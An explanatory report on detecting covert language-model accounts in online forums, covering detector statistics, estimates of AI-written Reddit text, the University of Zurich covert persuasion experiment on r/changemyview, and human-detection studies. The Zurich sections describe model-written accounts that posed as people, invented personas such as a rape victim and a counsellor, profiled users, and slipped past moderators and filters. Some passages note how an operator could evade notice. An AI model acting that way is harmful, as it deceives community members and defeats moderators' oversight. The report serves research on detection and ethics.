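# Can online communities detect covert language model participants?

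## What a covert participant is and how detection is scored

An online forum is a website where members post messages and reply to one another, mostly under invented names. Reddit, which much of the research on this subject draws on, consists of many thousands of topic communities called subreddits. Volunteer moderators make and enforce each subreddit's rules, and members vote posts and comments up or down. For most of the history of such sites, only a person could write a passable comment. Large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to write new text on request, can now do so too. OpenAI made one available to anyone with a browser when it released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

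A covert participant is an account that presents itself as a person and does not disclose that a language model writes some or all of its posts. A bot that identifies itself as a bot is not covert. To find covert participants, people can judge the wording of posts themselves or use a text detector, which is software that estimates from wording alone whether a model wrote a text. They can also check account signals, such as sign-up data, the timing and rate of posts, votes, and links with other accounts.

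### Who is behind the account

In a fully automated account, software picks a thread, passes it to a model and posts the reply without a person reading it first. In a semi-automated account, a model writes the text and a person reviews it or posts it. Some ordinary members write most of their own comments but occasionally paste in a model's answer or have a model polish a draft.

Forums have reason to treat fully automated, semi-automated and AI-assisted accounts differently. A fully automated account costs almost nothing per comment, so one operator can keep up hundreds of conversations at once, and there is no person in the conversation for other members to persuade. Someone who asks a model to fix their grammar still holds the opinion and had the experience they describe. Semi-automated accounts are harder to classify because a real person logs in and posts, but the argument, and perhaps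 the life story that supports it, may come entirely from the model. LinkedIn, a professional network rather than a forum, separates automation from assistance. Fortune (2026) reports that the company blocks hundreds of thousands of automated comment attempts a day but accepts that many people refine their thoughts with AI.

Marketers use covert accounts to recommend products. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* describes a newer reason to do this on Reddit, which is that AI search tools scrape the site, so praise planted there can reappear in a chatbot's answer. Influence operations, organized campaigns by governments or political groups, use covert accounts to push a position or make it look more popular than it is. Researchers use them to measure persuasion in a natural setting, as a University of Zurich team did on r/changemyview, a subreddit where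 people post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. Hobbyists build them to see whether they can pass as human.

### Three questions that people run together

An accusation that "this is a bot" can mean that a model wrote the text, that the account runs automatically, or that several accounts act together under one direction. Any of these can be true without the others. A nurse who has ChatGPT tidy up a comment has posted model-written text from an account that is neither automated nor coordinated. Ten employees who praise their firm's product in their own words are coordinated, but they use no model or automation. Text detectors can't identify fake votes, because votes contain no text. MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that Reddit removes nearly 2 million fake votes a day.

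A small study of kitchen-knife forums shows how far evidence on one question can fall short of the next. Vijeh, in *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, analyzed 51,129 comments from six knife subreddits to look for astroturfing, the practice of passing off paid promotion as spontaneous enthusiasm. The 5% of accounts that named brands most heavily wrote 11.3% of the brand mentions in threads asking what to buy, against 7.9% expected by chance. For one brand the figure was 31% against 8%. That looks like a campaign. But the accounts' histories went back 4.5 years and ranged over 66 subreddits, the same as in a comparison group, so the data establish concentration and leave open whether anyone paid for it. They don't bear on whether a model wrote the comments at all. (Vijeh's own article carries a note that AI drafted it from an outline before editing. A text detector might well flag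 it, and there is nothing covert about it.)

La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) note in *Machines in the Crowd?* that earlier research on social media mostly found machine-generated posts by looking for accounts that behaved in automated or coordinated ways. That approach misses ordinary members who paste in a paragraph from a chatbot. Their study scored the text instead. Among Reddit users with at least one flagged comment, the detector typically flagged between 10% and 40% of each user's comments. This pattern fits people who occasionally use a model better than it fits fully automated accounts, though a detector that misses many machine-generated comments would produce the same pattern.

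### Recall, false positives and the base rate

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, single out two error rates that anyone deploying a detector must consider. The false negative rate is the share of AI-written items that the detector labels as human, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written items that it labels as AI. Recall, the share of AI-written items that the detector flags, is one minus the false negative rate. These measures apply equally to a human reader or a team of moderators.

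A moderator looking at a flagged comment wants to know something else, namely how likely it is that a model really wrote this one. That is precision, the share of flagged items that are in fact AI-written. It depends on the detector and also on the base rate, which is the share of all items (or of all accounts, if accounts are what one is judging) that are AI-written before anyone applies a test. Write r for recall, f for the false positive rate and b for the base rate. AI-written items that the detector catches make up rb of everything on the forum. Human-written items that it flags by mistake make up f(1 − b). So

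precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends on how many of the comments are AI-written. For example, a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate might screen 10,000 comments. If 2% of them are AI-written, it catches 180 of those 200 and wrongly flags 98 of the 9,800 human comments, so its precision is 65%. If 20% are AI-written, it catches 1,800 and wrongly flags 80, and precision rises to 96%. If only 0.2% are AI-written, it catches 18 and wrongly flags about 100, so more than five in six flags are wrong.

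At low base rates, the false positive rate matters far more than recall. In the 2% case, raising recall from 90% to 100% increases precision only from 65% to 67%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% increases it to above 99%.

False positives also accumulate over a member's history. If each comment had an independent 1% chance of being falsely flagged, someone who had written 100 comments would have a 63% chance of at least one false flag. But Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) point out in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* that the rate varies with a writer's dialect and fluency, so an average of 1% can mean no flags for most members and repeated flags for a few.

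### Nobody has the answer key

These calculations need ground truth, meaning reliable knowledge of who or what wrote each item. Nobody has this for a live forum. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) studied millions of comments from Reddit's largest political forum in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*. They report that no direct information exists on whether a given comment came from a model, so they rely on indicators such as comment length and how predictable the wording is.

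Moderation records cannot be used to calculate recall, because they list only the accounts that moderators caught. A forum that banned 50 covert participants last year has a recall of 91% if there were 55 of them and 1% if there were 5,000, but its records would be the same in both cases. Even precision is hard to establish, since a banned member's denial doesn't prove that the ban was a mistake.

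Researchers can therefore measure recall in only two situations. In the first, the operator confesses, as the Zurich researchers did, and it becomes possible to check who had noticed. In the second, researchers stage a test with text they produced themselves, so they know its origin. The results of a staged test apply to a real forum only to the extent that the planted text resembles what real operators post, and those operators choose their own models and instructions.

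False positives are easier to measure, because text written before capable models arrived is almost certainly human. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which concerns scientific papers rather than forums, treats errors on recent papers as practically impossible to evaluate and tests its two methods on older ones. A commercial detector from Pangram flagged none of the older papers. A method based on the frequency of certain adjectives wrongly attributed 13.1% of the older review papers to language models.

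Once one has a false positive rate and some estimate of recall, one can correct a raw count. The share of items that a detector flags, call it p, equals rb + f(1 − b), the correct flags plus the mistaken ones. Solving for b gives

b = (p − f) / (r − f)

which is the adjustment that the statisticians Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that the study of scientific papers applies. The formula is sound, but its r still has to come from staged tests.

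### How much forum text is AI-written

The best recent estimate of the share of AI-written posts on a forum comes from Pangram, whose browser extension scores posts as people scroll past them. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the company analyzed 1,002,627 posts from five platforms that consenting users had seen, more than a third of them on Reddit. It classed 4.4% of the Reddit items as AI-written. The rate was 11.6% for top-level posts, which open a thread, and about 2% for replies. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* reports that, for April to June 2026, Pangram classed 3% of Reddit items between 50 and 250 words as AI-written and 13% of longer ones.

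False positives probably do little to inflate the 4.4%. Pangram puts its false positive rate at one in 10,000, which would mean some 37 mistaken flags among roughly 368,000 Reddit items. Missed AI text is the larger worry, because with the correction above, a recall of 90% would raise 4.4% to 4.9%, and a recall of 50% would raise it to 8.8%. Nobody knows the recall on text that people post to Reddit. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, told 404 Media that the data are likely a lower bound because people who install an AI detector probably block or mute AI posters more than others do.

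Some text is also too short to score. Pangram left out items under 50 words. Ibrahim and Zaki set a lower minimum of 200 characters, but about 56% of recent comments in advice communities and 73% in hobby communities still fell below it. The 4.4% therefore covers a minority of what people write on Reddit, and probably the part where model-written text is most common, since few people use a model to write a one-line joke.

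Older academic estimates are lower, and they show how easily detector error can obscure the share being measured. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on the output of 12 models and ran it over 982,440 Reddit comments. The flagged share rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in July 2024, but the same detector wrongly flagged 1.70% of Reddit comments known to be human. If recall was 98%, roughly in line with the detector's benchmark accuracy, correcting for these errors gives a share of about 0.8% for 2024 and a negative share for 2022. Since a negative share is impossible, the false positive rate must have differed between the two sets of human text by an amount not much smaller than the effect being measured.

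The choice of cutoff matters just as much. La Cava and colleagues examined 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024, counted only comments of at least 250 tokens (words or pieces of words), and flagged a comment only when their software gave a probability of 0.99 or more that a machine wrote it. Lowering the cutoff to 0.95 doubles the estimated share of machine-written comments. At the 0.99 cutoff, most communities had few flagged comments. Discussion forums, a group that includes r/changemyview, had the lowest shares, with a peak of 1.28% in r/politics. The highest monthly peak was 8.46%, in r/teenagers, but that figure is somewhat suspect because the software was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. Those earlier comments were repetitive and had little punctuation. The researchers attributed them to older text-generating tools, but it seems at least as likely that teenagers wrote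 them.

Two surveys of the wider web, covering pages of all kinds rather than forums in particular, illustrate the same point on a larger scale. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram's open detector over English-language pages collected in July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in 10%. The same detector had flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT, which roughly indicates its baseline false positive rate. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) drew on the same web archive a month later, used the same detector and a second one, corrected for false positives and misses, and estimated about 24%. The two teams sampled and weighted pages differently, so error correction may not explain the whole gap.

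Ibrahim and Zaki avoid the problem by not estimating a total. They compared average detector scores in 2021–22 and 2024–25 across types of subreddit, so that any constant bias in the detector cancels out, and found that the share of AI-written posts had risen 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities. They found no such difference for comments, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because in their own calibration neither detector could reliably distinguish human replies from those by two of the newer models, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5.2.

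All these figures count text rather than accounts, and a detector flags both the semi-automated marketer and the member who polished a draft with a language model. The share of accounts that are covert participants could be well below the share of posts that are AI-written, or above it if many such accounts post only short replies. For a moderator, the split between posts and replies matters more than the overall average. If we take Pangram's figures as base rates and keep the 90% recall and 1% false positive rate from the earlier example, about 92% of the flags on top-level posts would be correct. On replies, where most of the conversation takes place, more than a third of the flagged text would be human-written.

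## The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran covert accounts on r/changemyview to measure how well language models change people's minds. They later gave the moderators a list of these accounts, which provides the ground truth that a live forum normally lacks.

The researchers described their method and first results in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they circulated without their names. The moderators told the forum's members on 26 April 2025 in a long announcement, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025). (CMV is the members' abbreviation for the forum.)

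### How the accounts worked

r/changemyview had almost four million members at the time. Its rules require every direct reply to a post to challenge some part of the poster's opinion. When a reply changes the poster's view, the poster marks it with a delta, after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for change. Deltas are public, so anyone can count how often an account persuades people.

The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post's title and text. In the personalized condition, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the community-aligned condition, the reply came from a model that the researchers had trained further on comments that had earned deltas in the past, so that it would pick up the forum's style and unwritten norms. A reply then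 took shape as follows:

1. A model with web search screened out posts that required knowledge of anything after December 2023, the earliest date at which any of the models' training data ended.
2. Software assigned the post to a condition, balancing the three groups by topic and reading difficulty.
3. In the personalized condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the five attributes.
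4. Models drafted 16 candidate replies. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalized ones, and the specially trained version of GPT-4o wrote the community-aligned ones.
5. Another model judged the candidates in a knockout tournament until one was left.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay, typically around 15 minutes and never less than 10 or more than 180.

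These were leading models in 2024. Operators now have much stronger ones.

The researchers said that a member of their team had reviewed every comment to make sure that nothing harmful or unethical was posted. But their preregistered plan, as quoted in Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed review "before or shortly after" publication, so some comments may have been live before any researcher read them. Under the plan, reviewers were also to delete any comment that explicitly mentioned being AI-generated and drop the post from the study. Members therefore had little chance to see the most obvious giveaway, a comment that identified itself as AI-generated.

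### How often the accounts changed minds

Personalized comments earned a delta 18% of the time (95% confidence interval 13% to 25%), generic comments 17% (12% to 23%) and community-aligned comments 9% (5% to 14%). Human commenters earned one 3% of the time. Personalizing comments by guessing at the poster's identity made no measurable difference, and imitating the forum's style seems to have roughly halved the success rate. The average for personalized comments was higher than that of 99% of members who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year.

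These rates are based on 478 posts. The accounts had commented on 1,061, but the researchers excluded the more than half that were later deleted. Munger, a social scientist who runs online field experiments, objects that this is a textbook error. Deletion happens after the comment appears, so the remaining posts may be the ones where the comment was well received. Munger thinks this could explain the whole effect.

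The overall totals allow a rough check. 404 Media, whose article survives in full as Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, counted 1,783 comments and quoted the researchers as saying that these had earned 137 deltas. That rate is at most 7.7%, about half the average of the three conditions. The exclusions therefore probably did inflate the study's results, but the accounts still earned deltas at nearly three times the human baseline rate. The true gap may be wider, because Reddit hid some of the accounts' comments from other members, who couldn't award deltas to them.

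That still doesn't show that the models argued better than people do. As Munger points out, few members will write a couple of hundred careful words to a stranger within half an hour. A model can also invent whatever life story best suits the argument. The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025) notes that the comparison assumes no other member was using AI. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) adds that some of the users the accounts persuaded may themselves have been language models.

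The published counts of the accounts' comments don't match. The moderators later released an archive with Reddit's permission. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) found 1,532 comments in it, by 33 accounts in 1,515 threads. That is 251 fewer comments than 404 Media's total. Reddit's early removal of some accounts can't fully explain the difference, because 33 of the 34 accounts appear in the archive.

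The abstract's count of 1,061 posts is harder to reconcile with the archive's 1,515 threads. The researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was "still ongoing", so the count may be interim. But the abstract covers a period that runs into March, and by 17 March the experiment had ended and the researchers were writing to the moderators. At the accounts' usual pace of about 15 comments a day, the remaining weeks could account for about 250 of the 454 missing threads. The researchers may also have left out threads in which Reddit had hidden their comment, though they don't say so.

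### Who noticed

Reddit's automated systems detected some of the experiment's accounts. The researchers said that Reddit shadow-banned 21 of their 34 accounts within the first two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). That is a recall of 62% by account. A shadow-banned account can still read and post, but other members don't see what it posts.

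Recall was much lower when measured by comments rather than accounts. If the 21 accounts posted at the same pace as the rest, about one comment a day each, they wrote fewer than 300 of the 1,783 comments before Reddit stopped them. The other 13, which were still active when the researchers disclosed the experiment, would have written the rest. An operator who can easily create accounts needs to open only two or three for each one that lasts.

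There is also no sign that Reddit knew a language model was writing the posts from the accounts it banned. The researchers attributed the bans to spam filters, which respond to how an account behaves. A Reddit spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the platform had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known about the experiment. Both statements can be true, because a filter can hide an account without anyone learning that a model writes its posts. Reddit has not said how many real newcomers the same filters hid over those two weeks. Without that number, it is unclear whether 62% recall was a good result or came with too many real users hidden.

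The moderators noticed nothing. They learned of the study from the researchers' message, after it had ended.

The researchers wrote that ordinary members "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". News reports and later papers have repeated this as evidence that covert accounts can go undetected. There is some reason to doubt it, because the researchers designed the study to measure persuasion and introduced this remark with the word "incidentally". They don't describe how they looked for suspicion, or say whether they read the replies to comments on the 583 posts they discarded. They also ran the accounts themselves, and their warning about AI botnets is more striking if no members suspected anything.

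Rule 3 of the forum restricts public accusations against other members. The moderators expected this to be an obstacle even in their own announcement, so they assured members that the rule did not stop them from discussing the fake accounts. A member who suspected one of the accounts in January could have kept quiet, reported it privately, or broken the rule by accusing it publicly. Only a public accusation would have been visible to the researchers, and only until a moderator removed it.

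That may have happened. On Lemmy, a network of forums similar to Reddit, a participant wrote under a comment by a user called FauxLiving that a Reddit user had reported calling out one of the bots, but the moderators had deleted the accusation under this rule. The story is second-hand and comes without a link or a quotation, so it is weak evidence. If it is true, "never" is wrong, and the moderators removed the evidence against it by enforcing the rule.

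Thirteen accounts posted for about four months, and members' suspicions, if they had any, never led the moderators to discover the operation. The researchers and the moderators agree on this, although they had every reason to contradict each other. The sample is small, however. If each account had independently had a one-in-five chance of exposure, all 13 would have escaped about 5% of the time. The result therefore rules out that the community reliably catches such accounts, but not that it catches a few. The accounts were also hardly independent, since one team ran them all with one method.

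The conditions also favoured the operators. The accounts posted 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so an account almost never wrote twice in the same conversation. Members had a single polished comment to judge, and anyone who replied with a question usually got no answer, which is too common on Reddit to be evidence of a language model. The forum received around 7,000 posts a day, according to The Washington Post, so the accounts' 10 to 15 a day were about 0.2% of the traffic. At that base rate, as in the earlier example, most accusations would be wrong even if they came from a member who was very good at spotting language models, so a rule against making them looks more sensible.

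### Whether the wording could have given them away

Jaidka and Ahmed later analyzed the archived comments to find out how the accounts had argued. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to label each comment for its use of identity, its appeals to authority, and whether it agreed or disagreed with the person it answered. They also used it to identify eight kinds of biased reasoning, such as judging how common something is from one vivid case, which turned up in 44% of comments.

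The most quoted result is that 67% of the comments involved identity, a figure that combines two categories. In 43% of comments, the account claimed an identity or experience of its own, such as being a survivor or a professional. In 46%, the comment contained what the researchers call identity targeting, defined as a reference to characteristics of the person on the other side of the argument. Their published examples apply this definition loosely. One comment counts as targeting because it mentions teenagers in a discussion of whether teenagers seek out mental health diagnoses. The 43% figure is more meaningful for studying deception, since every one of those claims came from a program that had no such experience.

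The accounts also often claimed authority. Three-quarters of the comments referred to outside sources such as laws or research, and 65% appealed to personal experience. Some 93% contained disagreement and 73% contained agreement or concession, so the typical comment conceded a point and then disagreed. Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human arguments on the same forum, in which most comments made no claim to authority and agreement was about as common as disagreement. They conclude that the accounts reversed the human pattern on every dimension.

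The difference between the accounts and human commenters is probably real for authority but doubtful for disagreement. The human figures come from other threads in other studies, and Jaidka and Ahmed say a comparison within the same threads still needs to be done. The accounts posted almost entirely direct replies, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster. Members are free to agree in replies further down a thread, so a human sample that included those replies would show less disagreement for that reason alone.

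A watchful member could not have reliably used these traits to judge a single comment. Flagging every comment that referred to an outside source would have caught 75% of the accounts' comments. But with a base rate of 0.2%, half of the flags would be correct only if fewer than one human comment in 600 cited a source, and on a debating forum a great many do. Looking only at direct replies would raise the base rate, but hardly enough to make the method work. First-person stories are an even worse sign, because members value them and a false accusation would most hurt the people who tell the most painful ones.

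An account's whole history offers a more promising way to detect a model. The archive contains 657 comments with first-person identity claims, an average of about 20 per account. A real person might mention the same job 20 times, but a model that invents a new background for each argument will eventually contradict itself, and a reader who opened the account's profile could notice. It is unclear whether these accounts contradicted themselves, because Jaidka and Ahmed had each comment labelled separately and report no results by account.

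FauxLiving, a reader on Lemmy, describes a similar hunch that suspicious accounts argue "way too well" compared with most people online, and pick comments apart point by point with rebuttals that are on topic but misleading. This fits the mixture of concession, citation and attack in the archive fairly closely, but FauxLiving wrote it after the story broke and admits that the patterns "may or may not exist". The Atlantic's reporter read dozens of the comments, already knowing that a model had written them, and found most reasonable and genuine enough.

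All of this also reflects one operator's choices. The researchers wanted deltas and had a model pick the most promising of 16 drafts, which would favour confident, well-sourced and personal replies. An operator who wanted to go unnoticed could select dull replies instead.

### The dispute over ethics

The researchers knew they were breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. In their message to the moderators, they apologized but argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking it. Earlier studies of AI persuasion had put paid volunteers in artificial settings, where people know that someone is watching them. Asking for consent would have prevented the researchers from studying how people respond when they don't know that anyone is trying to persuade them, and malicious operators don't ask for consent either. The researchers added that a human had checked every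 comment, that none advocated harmful positions, and that the comments made up a negligible share of the forum's traffic.

The researchers also told members, less convincingly, that the accounts were not really bots and that the study honoured the spirit of the rule, because a person reviewed and posted each comment. It is hard to see how this honoured the rule's spirit, since the moderators call the forum "a decidedly human space" and a model still wrote the arguments.

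The moderators objected most to the identities the accounts had claimed. One posed as a rape victim, and others as a trauma counsellor specializing in abuse, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. Members answered these stories in good faith. The moderators also objected that a model had profiled people from their posting histories. The researchers replied that they had used only broad demographic attributes, but The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* points out that this reply doesn't fully match their preregistration.

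The moderators also denied that anyone had learned anything new from the study. OpenAI had recently used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions to test how persuasive its models are, without deceiving any members. The moderators said they had helped more than a dozen research teams before, but would have refused this one if it had asked.

The OpenAI comparison addresses persuasion well but detection poorly. People who have agreed to rate arguments for a study can judge which ones are convincing, but their ratings don't show whether a community would notice an impostor without being warned. The Zurich experiment could have tested this, and the results might have been the best justification for the deception, but the researchers made no systematic attempt to do so and collected this evidence less carefully than the rest.

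Academic opinion was strongly against the researchers. Amy Bruckman, a Georgia Tech professor who has long studied online communities, told The Atlantic it was "the worst internet-research ethics violation I have ever seen," which the magazine used as its headline. Some critics were less opposed to deception in principle. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told The Washington Post that high social value can sometimes justify it, but that researchers should involve the communities they study when they plan the work.

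Much of the argument was about whether the experiment had harmed anyone. The university's ethics commission at first told the moderators that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* and pointed to the distress in members' replies to the announcement. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University thought the study had damaged the forum itself, because members who can't be sure they are talking to people may stop trying to persuade one another. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist on Switzerland's national advisory commission, did not think low risk would settle the matter. She said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in research are doing the researchers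 a service and so must know about even small risks.

The researchers said that the ethics committee had approved their approach. According to the university, however, the committee reviewed a project of four studies in 2024 and called the one involving chatbots in online forums exceptionally challenging. It advised the team to justify the approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not fully comply with the rules, and they informed participants only afterward. The committee's advice is not legally binding, so it could not have stopped them. The moderators say that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the team switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

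### What happened afterwards

The moderators took about six weeks to go public because they first complained to the university and waited for its answer. The ethics commission replied that it had investigated carefully and the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It promised stricter scrutiny and said future studies would involve coordinating with communities beforehand. But the commission would not oppose publication, because it had no legal power to prevent it and considered the findings too important to suppress given what it saw as small risks.

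That position lasted a few days after the announcement. On 28 April, Lee called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit was sending formal legal demands to the university and the team. Reddit banned the remaining accounts and removed their comments. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had voluntarily decided not to publish, and that it would investigate how the study had come about (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers apologized to the members and said they had permanently stopped using the data.

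Neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands ended or what the investigation found. The press has not published the researchers' names. The moderators knew the principal investigator's name but withheld it, and one researcher told a colleague at Zurich that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

The researchers decided not to publish the full paper, but the abstract was already in circulation, and people still cite its most dramatic numbers when discussing AI persuasion. Without the paper, nobody can check how the researchers handled the deleted posts or how they looked for suspicion among users. Jaidka and Ahmed, working from the public archive, could not tell which model or condition had produced a given comment, so it is not known whether comments in the forum's own style were harder to spot than the others.

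It is hard to say how unusual the experiment was. Several scholars compared it with Facebook's emotional contagion study, which altered the news feeds of more than 689,000 users for a week in 2012 to see whether this changed the mood of their posts. Those users had not knowingly agreed to take part either, but Facebook did not invent people or write arguments. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) says companies are probably running many more unethical experiments with generative AI, under less oversight than academics face, but it gives no examples. Even if the claim is right, there may be no known examples, because the Zurich accounts came to light through a disclosure step in an academic protocol, and a company or government would have no such step.

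## How well individual readers tell people from models

The Zurich experiment did not establish how many members had doubts about the accounts. Staged experiments can measure how well people recognize a language model, but their participants knew that models had written some of the text. Forum members usually get no such warning, so the results describe readers who are more alert than typical members.

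### Tests that resemble a forum

In *The Collective Turing Test*, the study that most closely imitates Reddit, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real threads from December 2023 and had a model write a replacement for every comment. The generated threads kept the original reply structure and approximate word counts, so only the wording differed. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 70B, which anyone can download. Each of 203 participants saw about six pairs of threads and picked the one in each pair that people had written. They chose correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did better against GPT-4o (66%) than against Llama (56%). The prompt told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no persona or sample comments, so an operator who took more trouble could probably fool more people.

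The researchers compare readers' 39% error rate with the 30% traditionally associated with passing the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. The 30% threshold makes little sense here, because readers who couldn't tell the two threads apart at all would choose wrongly half the time. An error rate of 39% means they could still tell them apart a little.

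A forum reader has a harder task because they have no human-written version to compare with the suspect comment. Under signal detection theory, the standard statistical model of such judgements, someone who picks correctly from 61% of pairs would classify about 58% of single items correctly. If equally prone to both kinds of error, this reader would catch 58% of AI-written items and wrongly flag 42% of human-written ones. If 2% of all items were AI-written, fewer than 3% of the items this reader flagged would be AI-written. If the same reader were cautious enough to wrongly flag only 1% of human-written items, they would catch less than 3% of the AI-written ones.

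Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, showed 288 adults in the United Kingdom 50 Amazon reviews of household goods, one at a time. Half were real, and OpenAI's o1 model had written the other half. Participants classified 50.8% correctly, against 50% for guessing. They labeled 35.8% of the fake reviews as fake, and nearly as many of the real ones (34.2%).

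Fake reviews are close to what a covert marketer posts on a forum, and the real reviews in this study averaged only 36 words. But the researchers prepared the model unusually well. They analyzed thousands of real reviews, then told the model to vary its length, use some slang and make about five mistakes in every ten reviews. The study used only 25 fakes, all from one set of instructions, so it doesn't show how well people would spot fakes made with less preparation.

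Readers in the previous two studies could only read finished text. *LLMs Among Us* (2024) let participants talk to the accounts they were judging. A University of Notre Dame team set up a private server on Mastodon, a social network similar to Twitter, where people and bots discussed politics. According to the university's *AI Among Us*, the experiment ran for three rounds of four days, each with a different model: GPT-4, Llama 2 Chat and Claude 2. Participants then said which of the other accounts were bots, and 42% of their answers were correct.

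Participants in this experiment did somewhat worse than guessing. Tossing a coin for each account would have got about half of them right on average, whatever the mix of people and bots. Calling every account human would have done about as well, since *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024) reports totals of 36 people and 30 bots over the three rounds.

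Two features of the design may explain this. The bots wrote 2,566 of the 3,025 responses (85%), so participants who judged what was normal by the surrounding conversation were mostly learning how bots write. The researchers also assigned the human participants personas, written in the same way as the bots' instructions, which would make them harder to recognize by their natural way of talking. With so few participants, the shortfall below 50% could also be partly luck.

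In their follow-up, Radivojevic and colleagues showed excerpts from these discussions to 1,095 new readers. Each reader saw the first five responses in two threads and clicked on those they thought a bot had written. Accuracy was again 42%. Only 54 readers got all five responses right in one of their threads, and two did so in both. If readers had guessed by tossing coins, about 66 would be expected to do so in one thread and about one in both.

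These readers tended to assume that a response was human, which lowers accuracy when bots write most of the text. On a subreddit where 2% of comments are AI-written, someone who assumed that every comment was human would be 98% accurate but detect none of the AI-written ones. Accuracy in experiments with many bots is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on an ordinary forum unless the researchers also report recall and false positives.

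Schoolchildren did much better in a live game. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), small groups of middle-school students chatted anonymously with an equal number of AI doubles, each imitating one of the students. The doubles ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, low-cost model. After each 100-second round, the students voted on whom to eliminate. AI players received 79.3% of the votes on the first day and 86.7% on the second, even though the doubles had more information about the students on the second day. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

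Random voting would also have scored above 50% in this game, because three of each student's five fellow players were AI doubles, so a random first vote would be right 60% of the time. Each student also had one safe vote, since they could easily recognize their own double. The scores therefore overstate how well the students recognized one another's doubles. The students also had advantages over forum members, because they knew each other, were in the same room, and could question a suspect and get an immediate answer.

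### Which cues help and which mislead

Research on readers' cues largely builds on Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman's *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023). They asked people to judge job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host profiles, and found that people could not reliably pick out the AI-written ones. Readers treated first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but models use these too. Some other features did distinguish the two kinds of text, but readers made poor use of them. Because the mistakes were predictable, the researchers could choose AI-written profiles that readers found more human than those written by people.

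Later studies suggest that some cues work, but only against particular models and prompts. Bouleimen and colleagues asked participants how they had spotted the generated threads and analyzed the answers of the 58 people who scored at least 80%. About half mentioned formality or a lack of humour and irony (the article's text and table differ on which). Others mentioned missing typos and slang, too much agreement, needless explanation, politeness or repetitive language. About 14% mentioned length, although the researchers had matched the word counts. These readers may have been reacting to how little content the comments had for their length.

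The 58 participants behind this list may not have been experts. If all 203 participants had been equally skilled, each with a 61% chance of being right on every pair, about 51 would have scored as high as these 58 by luck alone. The list shows what people noticed, or think they noticed, but doesn't establish that those cues raised anyone's accuracy.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) measured separately which features distinguished human from model-written texts and which ones readers relied on. In two series of experiments, 3,824 participants in total read a short story involving something like irony or deception, followed by two answers to a question about it. A person wrote one answer and a model wrote the other, GPT-4 in the first series and GPT-5 in the second.

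GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and contained fewer typos. Readers relied mainly on length, which was a good sign to use. GPT-5's answers were much closer to human length, so the best signs became dense punctuation and, again, a lack of typos, but readers gave these signs little weight. A simple statistical model that combined a dozen such features could still tell GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4.

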